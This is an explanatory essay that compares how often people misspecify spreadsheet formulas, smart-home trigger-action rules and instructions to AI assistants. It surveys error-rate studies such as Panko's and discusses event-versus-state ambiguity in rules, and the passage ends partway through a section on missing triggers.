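# How often people misspecify spreadsheets, rules and instructions to AI assistants, and whether seeing the behaviour helps

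## What do a formula, a rule and an instruction to an AI assistant have in common?

End-user programming means setting up a computer's behaviour for your own purposes, rather than writing software for others. A teacher who builds a spreadsheet to work out grades is doing it, and so is someone who tells an email program to move newsletters into a folder. Most of these people never learned to program and would not call what they do programming. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) cites a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work. Many people now also give instructions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT in ordinary sentences.

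Ko and colleagues define a program broadly, as "a collection of specifications that may take variable inputs" and that a computer can carry out. The variable inputs matter most, because a program has to work on values that do not exist yet, while someone adding up a column by hand deals only with the numbers on the page. By this definition, an email rule and a heating schedule are both programs. Ko and colleagues define end-user programming by its purpose rather than the programmer's skill, so a professional developer who writes a quick script for her own use counts too. *Injectra* (2026), a paper on modifying desktop applications, still uses that definition. Below, though, "end user" means only a person who sets up a computer's behaviour to get their own work done and has no training in programming.

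Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* looks at what video recorders, boiler controls and web pages have in common when people say they are "programming" them. In each case, the user is no longer handling something visible and is instead "specifying behaviour to occur at some future time", often across many situations that nobody can inspect yet. This makes even short rules hard to write. One of Blackwell's examples is a keyboard macro, a recorded series of keystrokes. Someone recording a macro presses the right-arrow key until the cursor reaches the end of the line. The macro works on that line but fails on the next, which has a different number of characters. The person saw the cursor reach the right place while recording, but needed to use the "end of line" key for the macro to work on other lines.

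A sentence typed to an AI assistant fits this account fairly well. Blackwell had already counted speaking to a computer as a way of writing a program down, though an impoverished one. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) call writing prompts (instructions to a language model) "natural language programming". *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) describes a short lesson in prompting for end-user programmers, and *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026) treats "conversational programming" as a type of end-user programming that the general public may now be able to use.

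Not every prompt counts as programming. Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, adopts Blackwell's definition and excludes cases where the model simply produces a text or a picture. By this definition, asking ChatGPT for a short story is not programming, because nothing in the story specifies what a computer will do later. The distinction is worth keeping because it excludes much everyday chatbot use.

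### One request in three forms

Suppose a self-employed designer wants to "send my accountant every invoice over 500 pounds".

She could start with a spreadsheet. If her invoices sit in rows 2 to 200, with the amount in column D, Excel will list the large ones with this formula:

`=FILTER(A2:E200, D2:D200>500, "")`

Microsoft's *FILTER function* explains that the three parts are the range to return, a true-or-false test for each row, and what to show if no row passes. The formula only produces a list, so the designer has to attach the files and email them herself. To write the formula, she had to name a column that holds amounts either before or after tax, so she has settled the tax question whether or not she thought about it. She also had to give a range. The formula won't test an invoice in row 201 unless she keeps the data in an Excel table and refers to the table's columns by name, so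 that the range grows with the data.

Her second option is a filter rule, which sorts, hides or forwards items that match stated conditions. It is similar to the trigger-action rules ("if this happens, do that") used in smart homes. Gmail can forward matching messages automatically, but a filter can't test for the 500 pounds. The conditions in Google's *Refine searches in Gmail* include senders, words, dates and attachments, but none compares sums of money. The `larger:` condition refers to the size of the message. The designer therefore has to pick a stand-in, such as every message that has an attachment and contains the word "invoice", or everything from the three suppliers whose bills are usually large. According to Google's *Create rules to filter your emails*, a forwarding filter affects only new messages, so it would not forward last quarter's invoices.

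A rule that matches on a word can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Google's *Create a flow from scratch*, a help page for its automation tool Workspace Studio, describes a rule that looks for "Invoice" in an email's subject or body and drafts a reply confirming that the invoice has arrived. A client who writes "please send me your invoice" would trigger the same draft.

With an assistant, the designer has little to do beyond typing her sentence. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that respond to new Gmail messages. The user says what event to watch for and what to do, then reviews a trigger, a condition and a prompt. A Gmail task can filter by sender or subject, so the 500 pounds has to go into the prompt, and the model determines whether each message qualifies. Workspace Studio is similar. When it launched, 9to5Google (2025) reported an example in which the user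 asks for a label and a chat alert whenever an email contains a question for them, and Google's Gemini model identifies those emails.

Google's *Create a flow with Gemini AI* tells users to be specific, and gives "Handle emails from" followed by an address as a bad example. The designer's sentence is much better because it has an action, a recipient and a threshold, but it still leaves most of the following undecided.

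| | Formula | Filter rule | Instruction to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | She must give a column and a comparison | She cannot state it | She states it in words |
| Currency | A €600 invoice passes as 600 unless she adds a test for currency | No bearing, since the rule ignores amounts | "Pounds" is there, but euro invoices are open |
| Tax | Her choice of column settles it | No bearing | Open |
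| Duplicates | Both rows appear in the list | Both emails go out | Open |
| Credit notes (refunds against an earlier invoice) | A negative amount fails the test and drops out | Go out if they contain the chosen word | Open |

She also hasn't told the assistant whether she means the invoices she receives or the ones she issues. She may never notice this gap, and the assistant will probably fill it with a guess. The gap doesn't arise in her spreadsheet if it lists only one kind of invoice, or in her filter, because it works on incoming mail.

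So formulas and rules differ from instructions to an AI assistant in more than strictness. To write the formula, the designer had to make decisions about columns and ranges, some of which she made without realising it. The filter gave her no way to state the one condition she was sure about. She can include any condition in an instruction to an AI assistant, but she is required to specify almost nothing.

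### Where a wrong result comes from

Imagine that the accountant's file is missing an invoice he needed. One possible reason is that the designer wanted the wrong thing. Perhaps the accountant needs every invoice, whatever its size, and the 500-pound threshold was her own idea. Even a formula that applied the threshold correctly would then leave out invoices he needs. Ko and colleagues call statements of how a program should behave in the world "requirements", and they note that end users often do not know their requirements at the outset and discover them while building.

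She may instead have wanted the right thing but expressed it badly, perhaps by pointing the formula at the column before tax when she meant totals including tax. The formula would then leave out an invoice for £450, even though it comes to £540 with tax at 20%. This is misspecification, which means that a person's formula, rule or instruction doesn't match what they want because it omits something, is ambiguous or is wrong. When the problem is an omission, as with the credit notes missing from her sentence, it is usually called underspecification.

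The machine may also fail to do what a user correctly specified. Sarkar reproduces a case in which a user asked for all rows with a value below 40 in a certain column, and also all rows with a value above 53. The model wrote code that selected only the rows below 40.

This last kind of failure hardly matters with spreadsheets, because Excel calculates the formula as written. If the data are right and the list is wrong, the cause is almost always something a person wanted or wrote. The cause of an assistant's mistake is harder to identify. If the assistant skips a €600 invoice, it may have read "pounds" strictly, which is a fair reading of an incomplete sentence, or it may have misread the email.

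Researchers can distinguish a model's mistake from an omission in the instruction if they know in advance what the person wants. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 20 requirements for each of three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated 10 of them, and checked the model's output against all 20. The model is at fault when its output misses a stated requirement, but when the requirement was unstated, the omission is at least part of the cause. Records of real conversations don't include such a list, so researchers have to infer what the user wanted, and any error rate they calculate depends on that inference.

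Wanting and stating are also hard to separate. Ko and colleagues observe that end users may not even be conscious of their own requirements. A designer who has never thought about credit notes may have failed to state a wish, or may not have had one. A workable test is to show her a credit note and ask how it should be handled. If she answers at once, she had the wish and her instruction omitted it, but if she has to ring the accountant first, it is hard to blame the wording of her instruction.

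### Error rates and what they count

Spreadsheet errors are common, and researchers have been counting them since the 1990s. Stating how often they occur requires a denominator. A standard measure is the cell error rate, which is the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an original error. It excludes cells that are wrong only because they depend on another wrong cell.

If each cell independently had a 1% chance of containing an error (an invented rate), the chance that a spreadsheet with *n* such cells contained at least one error would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% for 100 cells and more than 99% for 500. A set of large spreadsheets can therefore have errors in only 1% of cells but in nearly every file. This conversion is rough, because real errors probably cluster, with some people and some formulas more error-prone than others.

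With rules, the error rate depends on what you count. Suppose the designer's filter handles everything correctly except credit notes, which make up 2 of every 100 emails it acts on. Her error rate is 2% if you count emails, but 100% if you count rules, because the one rule she wrote is wrong. Studies that set people a task and mark the answer right or wrong count tasks instead, and a longer task gives people more chances to make a mistake.

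Conversations with an assistant may be the most awkward unit for counting errors. The designer might give a poor instruction, see the result, correct herself and have what she wanted by her third message. Counting by message would record a failure and a repair, while counting by conversation would record only a success. Yang and colleagues use a third unit, the requirement. If an error rate per cell is compared with one per conversation, the lower rate therefore doesn't show which people were more careful. To convert one rate into the other, a reader would need to know how many chances for error each unit contains and how the errors cluster.

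### One-off requests and standing instructions

The designer could also have dragged one PDF invoice into a chat window and asked whether it came to more than 500 pounds. That would be a one-off request, an instruction for a single task whose result the user sees at once. A standing instruction is one the assistant applies to many later cases, most of which the user has not seen when writing it. "Send my accountant every invoice over 500 pounds" is a standing instruction because of the word "every".

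*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test for personal assistants, gives the assistant an opening message that contains both a request, such as booking a flight, and instructions to take the cheapest suitable option, stay under a budget and buy no unrequested extras. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), another such test, has a similar idea, the "standing rule", which is a long-term preference that holds across a user's future tasks. Ordinary users also write standing instructions, for instance in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026).

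A misspecified standing instruction can do more harm than a misspecified one-off prompt. Yang and colleagues point out that an end user's prompt is typically a one-off and succeeds once it yields one satisfactory response, while a developer's prompt has to work for many different inputs. A standing instruction also has to work for many inputs, even when an end user writes it. A user's event-triggered tasks in ChatGPT can run up to 720 times a day in total, so a badly worded condition can trigger many runs before anyone checks it, although some actions wait for approval.

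Formulas and rules mostly resemble standing instructions, though Sarkar notes that a lot of end-user programming consists of scripts that people use once to clean up some data and then throw away. Everyday use of assistants is mostly one-off. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. About four in ten US adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) said they use chatbots to search for information. These categories don't exactly match the distinction between standing and one-off instructions, but a person who looks something up or has an email rewritten normally sees the result immediately.

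Anthropic (2026) reported in June that most use of its assistant Claude a year earlier was conversation, but that sessions now increasingly consist of long-running tasks. These tasks fall between a conversation and a formula or rule, since the user asks once but may not watch the many steps that follow. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) lists several new products that keep working between conversations and return to the user when they need approval. The more people use assistants in this way, the more their instructions resemble the formulas and rules that researchers have already studied.

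That resemblance raises two questions. The first is how often end users misspecify what they want in each form, and whether the rates measured for spreadsheets and rules predict the rate for instructions to assistants. The second is whether visibility reduces these errors. Visibility here means any feature that shows people what their formula, rule or instruction does or will do, or how much of it they have tested.

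## How often do people make errors in spreadsheets?

People who build a spreadsheet on their own typically make errors in 1% to 5% of its cells. Researchers know this mainly from laboratory studies, in which they ask people to build a spreadsheet that solves a problem described in words, then compare the result with a known answer. They have also inspected spreadsheets that organisations already use, but these usually have no known answer.

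Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected both kinds of study since the 1990s. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone and made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. Professional programmers do only a little better, with average error rates of 1.9% to 3.7% of program lines in four large collections of code inspections from industry. Panko puts the usual error rate for simple but nontrivial mental work, such as writing or calculating, at 1% to 5%.

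Error rates vary widely around the average. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists the experiments up to that year. On a deliberately simple task, 168 undergraduates made errors in 2.1% of cells. On another task, 42 undergraduates working alone made errors in 5.6% of cells. Two studies that counted errors before people could correct them found rates of 9.3% and 21%. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, warn against reading such figures as rates for finished work. They point out that a typist might hit the wrong key 5% to 10% of the time and still produce a document with far fewer than 1% of its characters wrong.

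The 3.9% also applies only to people working alone. In one experiment, the cell error rate was 4.6% for individuals and 1.0% for groups of three on the same task. Offices may have lower error rates than lone students for this reason. Powell and colleagues cite a field study by Nardi and Miller in which more than one person had helped to build or debug every spreadsheet.

### From cells to whole spreadsheets

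One wrong cell in 25 may not sound like much, but a total usually depends on many cells. The earlier conversion, which used an invented rate of 1%, works for any cell error rate *p* as long as errors are independent, meaning that an error in one cell makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. All *n* cells are then right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is:

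1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 3.9%, the chance of at least one error in 25 cells is 1 − 0.961²⁵, or about 63%. With 100 cells it is about 98%. The chance passes one half at 18 cells, which is fewer than many household budgets have. This count includes only cells that feed the result, since errors in other cells don't affect it. The arrangement doesn't matter, so one chain of 100 cells counts the same as 25 chains of four.

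The laboratory results fit this formula fairly well. Among the 35 students whose cell error rate was 4.6%, 86% made at least one error. The formula gives 86% for a spreadsheet of 42 cells, and most of the spreadsheets in these experiments had 25 to 50. On the simple task, 102 undergraduates had a cell error rate of 2.2%, and 35% of their spreadsheets were wrong. The formula gives 43% for 25 cells, so the errors may have been concentrated in some people's spreadsheets.

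Copying is the most obvious way real spreadsheets break the independence assumption. Someone who writes a wrong formula and drags it down 500 rows has made one mistake, even though 501 cells are wrong. Bradley and McDaid (2009), in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, therefore count only unique formulas, treating a formula and its adjacent copies as one. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, similarly counted unique formulas in six spreadsheets she had reviewed. One contained 144,378 formula cells but only 284 unique formulas. Assuming 1% of unique formulas are wrong, she calculated a 94% chance of at least one error in that spreadsheet, and chances ranging from 31% to 97% for the six individually.

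### What kinds of errors people make

Panko and Richard Halverson sorted errors that make a result wrong into three types, defined in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008). Mechanical errors are slips such as typing the wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. Logic errors are formulas that use the wrong method or fail to carry out the right one. Omission errors leave out something the spreadsheet should contain.

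*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) describes real cases that seem to match each type. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that a mistyped date had cost it about $92 million. A risk model at JPMorgan divided by a sum instead of an average. In 2026 the Hobart Cup, a 2,400-metre horse race, was about 37 metres too short because a spreadsheet of starting positions left out a known detail about where the course begins.

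The types are reasonably easy to apply when the right answer is known. In Panko and Halverson's first experiment, two researchers independently identified the same 209 errors and disagreed about the type of only one mistake, which three participants had made. But the share of each type changes a lot from task to task:

| Experiment | Logic | Mechanical | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko and Halverson | 45% | 23% | 31% |
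| Panko and Sprague, wall task | 44% | 3% | 53% |
| 82 people building an income statement (published shares add up to 90%) | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The simple task mentioned above is the "wall task", which Panko designed to need no specialist knowledge such as accounting. People still made plenty of logic errors, so ignorance of the subject can't fully explain them. The high share of omissions has more to do with the wording. The instructions said that crews of two would build each wall, working "three eight-hour days", so one wall takes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Almost everyone who made an omission error left out one of those three numbers. Leaving out the crew size gives 24 hours, and leaving out the length of the day gives 6.

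Panko calls this an anomaly of the wording and attributes it to overloaded memory. The participants had read the number but forgot it before writing the formula. The designer who asked for her invoices, by contrast, may never have considered credit notes, although in both cases the computer lacked something it needed. A clearer sentence would probably have lowered the 53%, so it is a poor guide to how often people leave things out in general.

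Brown and Gould's 1987 experiment avoids that problem of wording and shows how much omissions can matter. Nine experienced developers each built three spreadsheets from written descriptions. Without counting omissions, 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors. Counting omissions, 63% did. Those percentages work out to 12 and 17 of the 27 spreadsheets, so five had only omission errors. Someone checking the formulas in those five without the description might well have found nothing wrong.

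### Experience and confidence

Experience helps less than one might expect. Panko and Sprague gave the wall task to undergraduates, MBA students with little or no experience building spreadsheets, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of that experience. The groups' cell error rates were 2.2%, 2.1% and 1.1%, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference, because the most experienced group had only 17 people, about four of whom got the spreadsheet wrong. The halving may well be real. In the research on other skilled work that Panko summarises, inexperienced people commonly make about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and error rates hardly fall after the first six months. But even if experience halves the error rate from 3.9% to 1.95%, the chance of at least one error among 100 dependent cells is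 still 86%.

People who have made errors rarely suspect it. Panko and Featherman asked students who had built a spreadsheet how likely they were to have made an error. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, but 86% of the students had made one. At a class debriefing, well over half of the class raised their hands to say they believed they were among the 14% who had made no errors.

Panko thinks this happens because people notice the errors they fix but don't know how many remain, so each correction makes them think they are being careful. In an unpublished study he describes, developers said they could not see how their spreadsheets could contain errors after spending so much time testing them, though they always added that everyone makes mistakes.

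Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, senior managers and analysts for *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, and almost all of them said spreadsheet errors are common. Someone could probably believe this and still trust their own spreadsheet.

### Spreadsheets already in use

The laboratory error rates come from student exercises, so they need checking against spreadsheets that companies use. Panko combines six sets of intensive inspections, which covered 85 spreadsheets and took several days for each. Inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Where they measured cell error rates, these ranged from 1.2% to 2.5%.

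The 1.2% to 2.5% comes from only three spreadsheets. Panko had also reported in 2000 that Butler, of the UK customs and tax authority, audited seven tax spreadsheets and found errors in only 0.4% of formula cells. The 2016 table omits this rate, although it counts the seven spreadsheets towards the 94%. In the earlier paper, Panko questioned the 0.4% because Butler's method probably could not catch most errors, but also allowed that the rate might be low because the makers were careful and the calculations simple.

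Thirty of the 85 spreadsheets come from Lawrence and Lee, whose auditors examined models for financing projects. Powell and colleagues point out that these auditors reported "issues" to discuss with the makers, which need not be errors, and that they were looking at first versions, which the makers then revised six times on average. This is a serious objection to an older average of Panko's, a cell error rate of 5.2%, which relied heavily on Lawrence and Lee. It matters less for the 94%, because about 50 of the other 55 spreadsheets, or 91%, had errors.

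The bigger worry is that the 85 audited spreadsheets weren't chosen at random. Pryor notes that samples like this could be biased towards spreadsheets that someone already suspected, or towards useful ones that had already had more scrutiny. The auditors also defined errors differently. Coopers and Lybrand counted a spreadsheet only if it was off by at least 5%, and KPMG counted "major errors", while other inspectors counted smaller ones. When Panko included older audits in 2000, 24% of the 367 spreadsheets had errors. But 273 of the 367 were tax spreadsheets from an earlier study by Butler, who reported only errors large enough to require more tax.

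In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 50 working spreadsheets and found lower error rates, between 0.8% and 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. Bradley and McDaid give the figures as 1.79% of 270,722 formulas, or 0.87% after removing poor practices that did not produce a wrong result. A typical poor practice is typing a tax rate straight into a formula instead of giving it its own cell.

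Panko objects that these inspections took an average of only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, compared with about a person-week for the inspections that found error rates of 1.2% to 2.5%. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that the inspectors simply received the spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues largely concede this second point. They could not talk to the makers, so they sometimes accepted suspicious formulas that they could not be sure were wrong. Panko seems right that the inspections missed errors, since people checking spreadsheets in experiments find only about 60% of them on average. But if the inspectors also found 60%, correcting for the missed errors would raise the rate from 0.87% to roughly 1.5%, which is still well below 3.9%.

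The next audit dealt with the problem of access. Five organisations each supplied five volunteers, and each volunteer chose one spreadsheet they understood well. Two researchers audited every spreadsheet separately, then pooled their findings and discussed them with the spreadsheet's maker. Of the 381 issues they raised, 117 turned out to be errors. Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets (64%) had at least one error.

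Many of the errors were also harmless. Forty-seven of the 117 had no effect on any number, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but the right cell held the same value. By Bradley and McDaid's count, only ten of the 25 spreadsheets had an error that changed a result, with effects ranging from about $217,000 to $110 million. Some makers knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and left it alone because it gave the right answer. This is slight evidence against overconfidence, though they may also have been too quick to excuse their own work.

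The errors were very unevenly spread. All five spreadsheets from one small consulting firm were free of errors, while two from another organisation had 22 and 44. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) argues that chance alone can't produce a large error-free spreadsheet, so the firm must have tested every cell repeatedly or had some other process that researchers don't know about. Because errors cluster in this way, the formula overstates how many spreadsheets contain an error when it uses an average rate. The average is also a poor guide to any particular firm.

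With that reservation, the formula shows how much the disagreement over cell error rates matters:

| Cell error rate | Chance of an error in 25 cells | Chance of an error in 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Butler's seven tax spreadsheets) | 10% | 33% |
| 0.87% (Powell and colleagues, wrong results only) | 20% | 58% |
| 1.2% (lowest rate in the intensive inspections) | 26% | 70% |
| 2.5% (highest rate in the intensive inspections) | 47% | 92% |
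| 3.9% (laboratory average) | 63% | 98% |

The choice of error rate matters mainly for small spreadsheets, where it determines whether an error is unlikely or probable. In a large spreadsheet with 500 unique formulas, even the 0.4% rate gives an 87% chance of at least one error.

All of the field rates probably miss almost all errors of omission, because an inspector who sees only the finished spreadsheet can't easily tell that its maker forgot something. Powell and colleagues use "omission error" to mean a formula that refers to a blank cell, which is much narrower than Panko's definition. They say that errors in how people formulated the problem may be the most consequential, and that they knew in advance an audit would not reveal them.

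Pryor describes having to review whether a spreadsheet properly handled capital allowances, a form of tax relief that matters a great deal in the industry concerned. Nobody would tell her what the proper treatment was, and nobody had told the developer either. So the field rates mostly measure whether formulas do something sensible, and much less whether the spreadsheet does what somebody wanted.

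### Newer studies, and spreadsheets made with AI help

The 94% figure returned to the news in 2024, when Slashdot's *Study Finds 94% of Business Spreadsheets Have Critical Errors* covered a review by Poon and colleagues in *Frontiers of Computer Science*. According to Xataka On's *A New Study Says 94% of Excel Tables Contain Errors*, the team analysed research from the past 35 years. The review therefore summarises earlier work rather than inspecting current spreadsheets, and its match with Panko's figure should not count as independent confirmation.

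Thorne and Collins classified 121 spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026 and found that 71 came from errors in formulas, data entry or data handling, which occurred in every period. Their archive contains only failures that became public, so it can't be used to estimate how often spreadsheets fail. For an error rate, they still cite the older range of 1% to 5% of cells.

One recent experiment looks at what happens after someone has written a correct formula. In *Kale*, Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) first asked five graduate students to predict how a spreadsheet would behave when its rows changed. All five were wrong about what happens when a formula adds up cells B2 to B7 and someone inserts a row directly above B2. They expected the total to include the new row, or the range to stay as it was, but the range moves down by one and leaves the new row out. Across three questions about inserting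 rows, seven of 15 answers were correct.

In the main experiment, 12 people restructured tables in Google Sheets and often introduced errors of this kind. Most laboratory studies stop when the person finishes building the spreadsheet, so their error rates don't include such errors. They also don't include cases where a user types a number over a formula. According to Panko, an Australian mining company's audit found this in about 30% of its spreadsheets.

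No comparable cell error rate seems to exist yet for end users who build spreadsheets with AI help. The nearest evidence concerns AI agents working alone. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests them on complete business tasks, such as finding and fixing errors in a workbook. Claude Opus 4.6's failures came mainly from inspecting the spreadsheet too little or choosing the wrong cells to change. Choosing the wrong cells looks a lot like a person's pointing error. Two coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code, made plausible edits but reached an accuracy of only 8.66%.

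These results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. They also can't be compared directly with the 3.9%, because a task can require many correct cells and one error may make the whole task fail. Language models may be more useful for checking spreadsheets. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors that researchers had planted in a small spreadsheet, but Copilot found only four.

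An assistant that writes the formulas should prevent some typing and pointing errors. It might also have included the crew size in the wall task, since the instructions gave it. The Hobart Cup spreadsheet is a harder case, because people knew the missing fact but had not written it down.

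## How often do people write rules that do not do what they meant?

Rules have no equivalent of the cell error rate. In the studies that give figures, the share of people or rules that went wrong ranges from under 10% to 100%, because the tasks and what researchers counted both vary widely. Most of this research is about trigger-action rules in smart homes, which are usually too short for the typing and pointing errors people make in spreadsheets. The errors researchers describe are mostly about when a rule acts or something its writer left out.

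### A rule that reads well and misfires

Suppose a woman with a motorised window writes the rule "if it is raining and I am home, close the window". She goes out and leaves the window open. It starts raining at 3:00 and she gets home at 4:00. At 4:20, while it is still raining, she burns some toast and wants the window open to let the smoke out. The window's behaviour depends on how the software interprets "if".

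| How the software interprets the rule | 3:00, rain starts | 4:00, she gets home | 4:20, she wants it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act once, when both conditions have become true | Stays open | Closes | She opens it and it stays open |
| Keep acting for as long as both conditions are true | Stays open | Closes | She opens it and it closes again |
| Act when rain starts, provided she is home | Stays open | Stays open | It is still open |

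All three are fair readings of her sentence. She probably meant the first, and would discover the others when her carpet got wet or her kitchen filled with smoke.

The window also stays open at 3:00 under every interpretation of the rule, even though rain is coming in and nobody is home to close it. She wrote "and I am home", so the software correctly does nothing. She may have had a reason for that condition, such as a cat that likes to sit on the sill. If she didn't, she included a condition she never wanted, and the software can't detect the mistake.

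What happens at 4:00 and 4:20 depends on the difference between events and states. In *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error*, Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner define an event as an instantaneous signal, such as a door opening, and a state as a condition that is true or false over a period, such as the door being open. In an example from *Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), "it starts raining" is an event and "it is raining" is a state. The window rule combines two states and no event, so it doesn't specify when the software should act. Palekar and colleagues point out that, taken literally, a rule like this acts continuously while both states are true.

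Combining two events causes the opposite problem. Someone who wants a record of the days they get to work on time might write a rule that sends an email "if I arrive at work and it is 9am". If the software treats both parts as events, it sends the email only when the person arrives at exactly 9am, and not when they arrive at 8:50.

The owner of the window has to write two rules to get the behaviour in the first row of the table if her software requires one event per rule. One rule runs when it starts raining, if she is home, and the other runs when she gets home, if it is raining. If she expects the window to open again after the rain, she needs a third rule.

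### How well people read rules

Huang and Cakmak (2015) drew attention to this distinction in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* and ran two user studies on it. People interpreted the behaviour of rules inconsistently and made errors when trying to create rules that would produce a given behaviour. Huang and Cakmak also sorted actions by how long they last. Sending an email is over at once, but a light that a rule switches on stays on until something switches it off. One of the errors that Palekar and colleagues take from this work is writing the rule that turns the light on but forgetting the one that turns it off.

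In a larger online study, *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) identified ten classes of bug involving the order in which rules run, their timing, and users' mistaken expectations. They showed 153 participants ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked them to predict what each rule would do. For most of the classes, participants found it harder to predict the behaviour correctly when the bug was present.

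One of the bugs involves a rule that orders a pizza if its owner comes within a mile of a pizza shop. The owner presumably wants one pizza, but Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022) explain in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* that this kind of software checks its rules repeatedly. If it treats being near the shop as an ongoing state, it keeps ordering pizzas until the owner is more than a mile away. Even a rule with only one condition can therefore go wrong over timing.

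The prediction study is good evidence that these bugs are hard to see, but much weaker evidence about how often people write them, because the researchers wrote the rules and decided that half should be faulty. Still, someone who can't predict what a faulty rule will do by reading it is unlikely to notice the fault in a rule of their own. Even people who know that something is wrong may not be able to fix it. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), 30 people spent a total of 84 hours on faulty rules in a simulated home, and those without special tools were often unable to fix them.

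Some of the confusion may come from the word "if", which can introduce either an event or a state. Zancanaro and colleagues tested a fixed form of rule that instead used "when" to introduce a single event and "while" to introduce any states that had to hold at the time. Participants read eight scenarios, each with a goal and a set of rules, and judged whether the rules would achieve the goal. They understood the rules better in this form than with "if".

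A later experiment with 85 non-programmers, reported in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025), makes the benefit look less certain. Participants tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states, as the earlier study would suggest. But "when", like "if", may not have helped them tell events from states.

The two results are compatible if "when" is clear mainly because it is paired with "while". A reader who sees both words in the same rule can contrast them, and in the earlier study the form also allowed only one event. "When" on its own is looser in everyday speech, since people say both "when it starts raining" and "when it's raining". Changing the window rule to "when it is raining and I am home" would therefore not fix it. "When it starts raining while I am home" is much clearer, partly because of the verb "starts". Andrao and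 colleagues also found that the form of the verb matters.

### Why the picture may be better than this

Most of the behaviours people want from a smart home need only one trigger. According to Zancanaro and colleagues' summary, Ur and colleagues collected 1,590 smart-home programs from more than 300 online workers. One trigger and one action were enough for 77.9% of the behaviours people wanted, and another 5.2% needed one trigger and several actions. The other 16.9% needed more than one trigger, so people could combine two states or two events only in those.

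Andrao, in *End-User Programming for Smart Educational Devices*, cites several studies in which end users, whatever their programming experience, created programs with multiple triggers and actions. These findings are some evidence against the idea that people can't handle "and" in rules.

Some of these errors are also hard to make on commercial products. Palekar and colleagues checked eight in January 2019, including Amazon Alexa, Google Home and the rule service IFTTT ("If This Then That"), and none accepted a rule that combined two events or two states in the ambiguous way. Two of them deliberately prevented such rules. Stringify showed an error message when the user tried to save one, and SmartRules made users choose between "if" with events and "while" with states. The other six lacked the features needed to write one. Much of the earlier research used imaginary platforms or systems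 meant for technically skilled people, so the errors it found may have been rarer in ordinary homes.

Some of the 77.9% may only look simple, because the figure is based on the rules people said they wanted, and someone who forgets a condition will describe a simple rule. Palekar and colleagues give the example of a rule that turns off the porch light at 11pm. It has one trigger and one action and looks complete, until its owner comes home at midnight to a dark porch and realises that the rule should have applied only when they were already in. Ur and colleagues' figures can't be used to separate rules like this one from rules that really are simple.

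Product limits don't prevent this error either. Palekar and colleagues marked missing triggers as "not applicable" on five of the eight products because, under their definition, people could not make the error there. But a user of one of those five who remembers the extra condition still can't add it, just as the designer in the earlier example couldn't put 500 pounds into a Gmail filter. The rule still fails to do what the person wants in the same way, although this is no longer the person's mistake.

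### Conditions that people leave out

Software can detect two clashing states from the rule alone, but to detect an omission it would need to know what the person wanted. Palekar and colleagues sort their nine classes of error on this basis, with missing triggers and missing actions in a separate group that software can neither detect nor prevent automatically. If a rule locks the front and back doors at 9pm, software can't tell from the rule whether the person forgot the basement door or leaves it unlocked for a lodger.

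In *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes* (2016), Nandi and Ernst tried to count missing triggers in rules that people had written for themselves. They took 96 rules from links on the wiki of openHAB, a free home-automation system, and built a tool called TrigGen to check them. An openHAB rule lists the changes that set it off, followed by a short script that can check the state of other devices before it acts. TrigGen finds every device whose state could affect the script's outcome, and reports a missing trigger if a change in one of those devices doesn't set off the rule. It reported missing triggers in 77 of the 96 rules (80%).

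One of the rules switches on Christmas lamps if the household is at home and awake, but it runs only when somebody wakes up. A family that comes home in the evening therefore finds the lamps off. Another rule is supposed to stop the house from being in "away" and "sleeping" mode at once, but it checks only when "away" changes. If "sleeping" comes on while everyone is out, both modes are on. In a home with a rule that silences visitor alerts in "sleeping" mode, the alerts would then stop while the house is empty.

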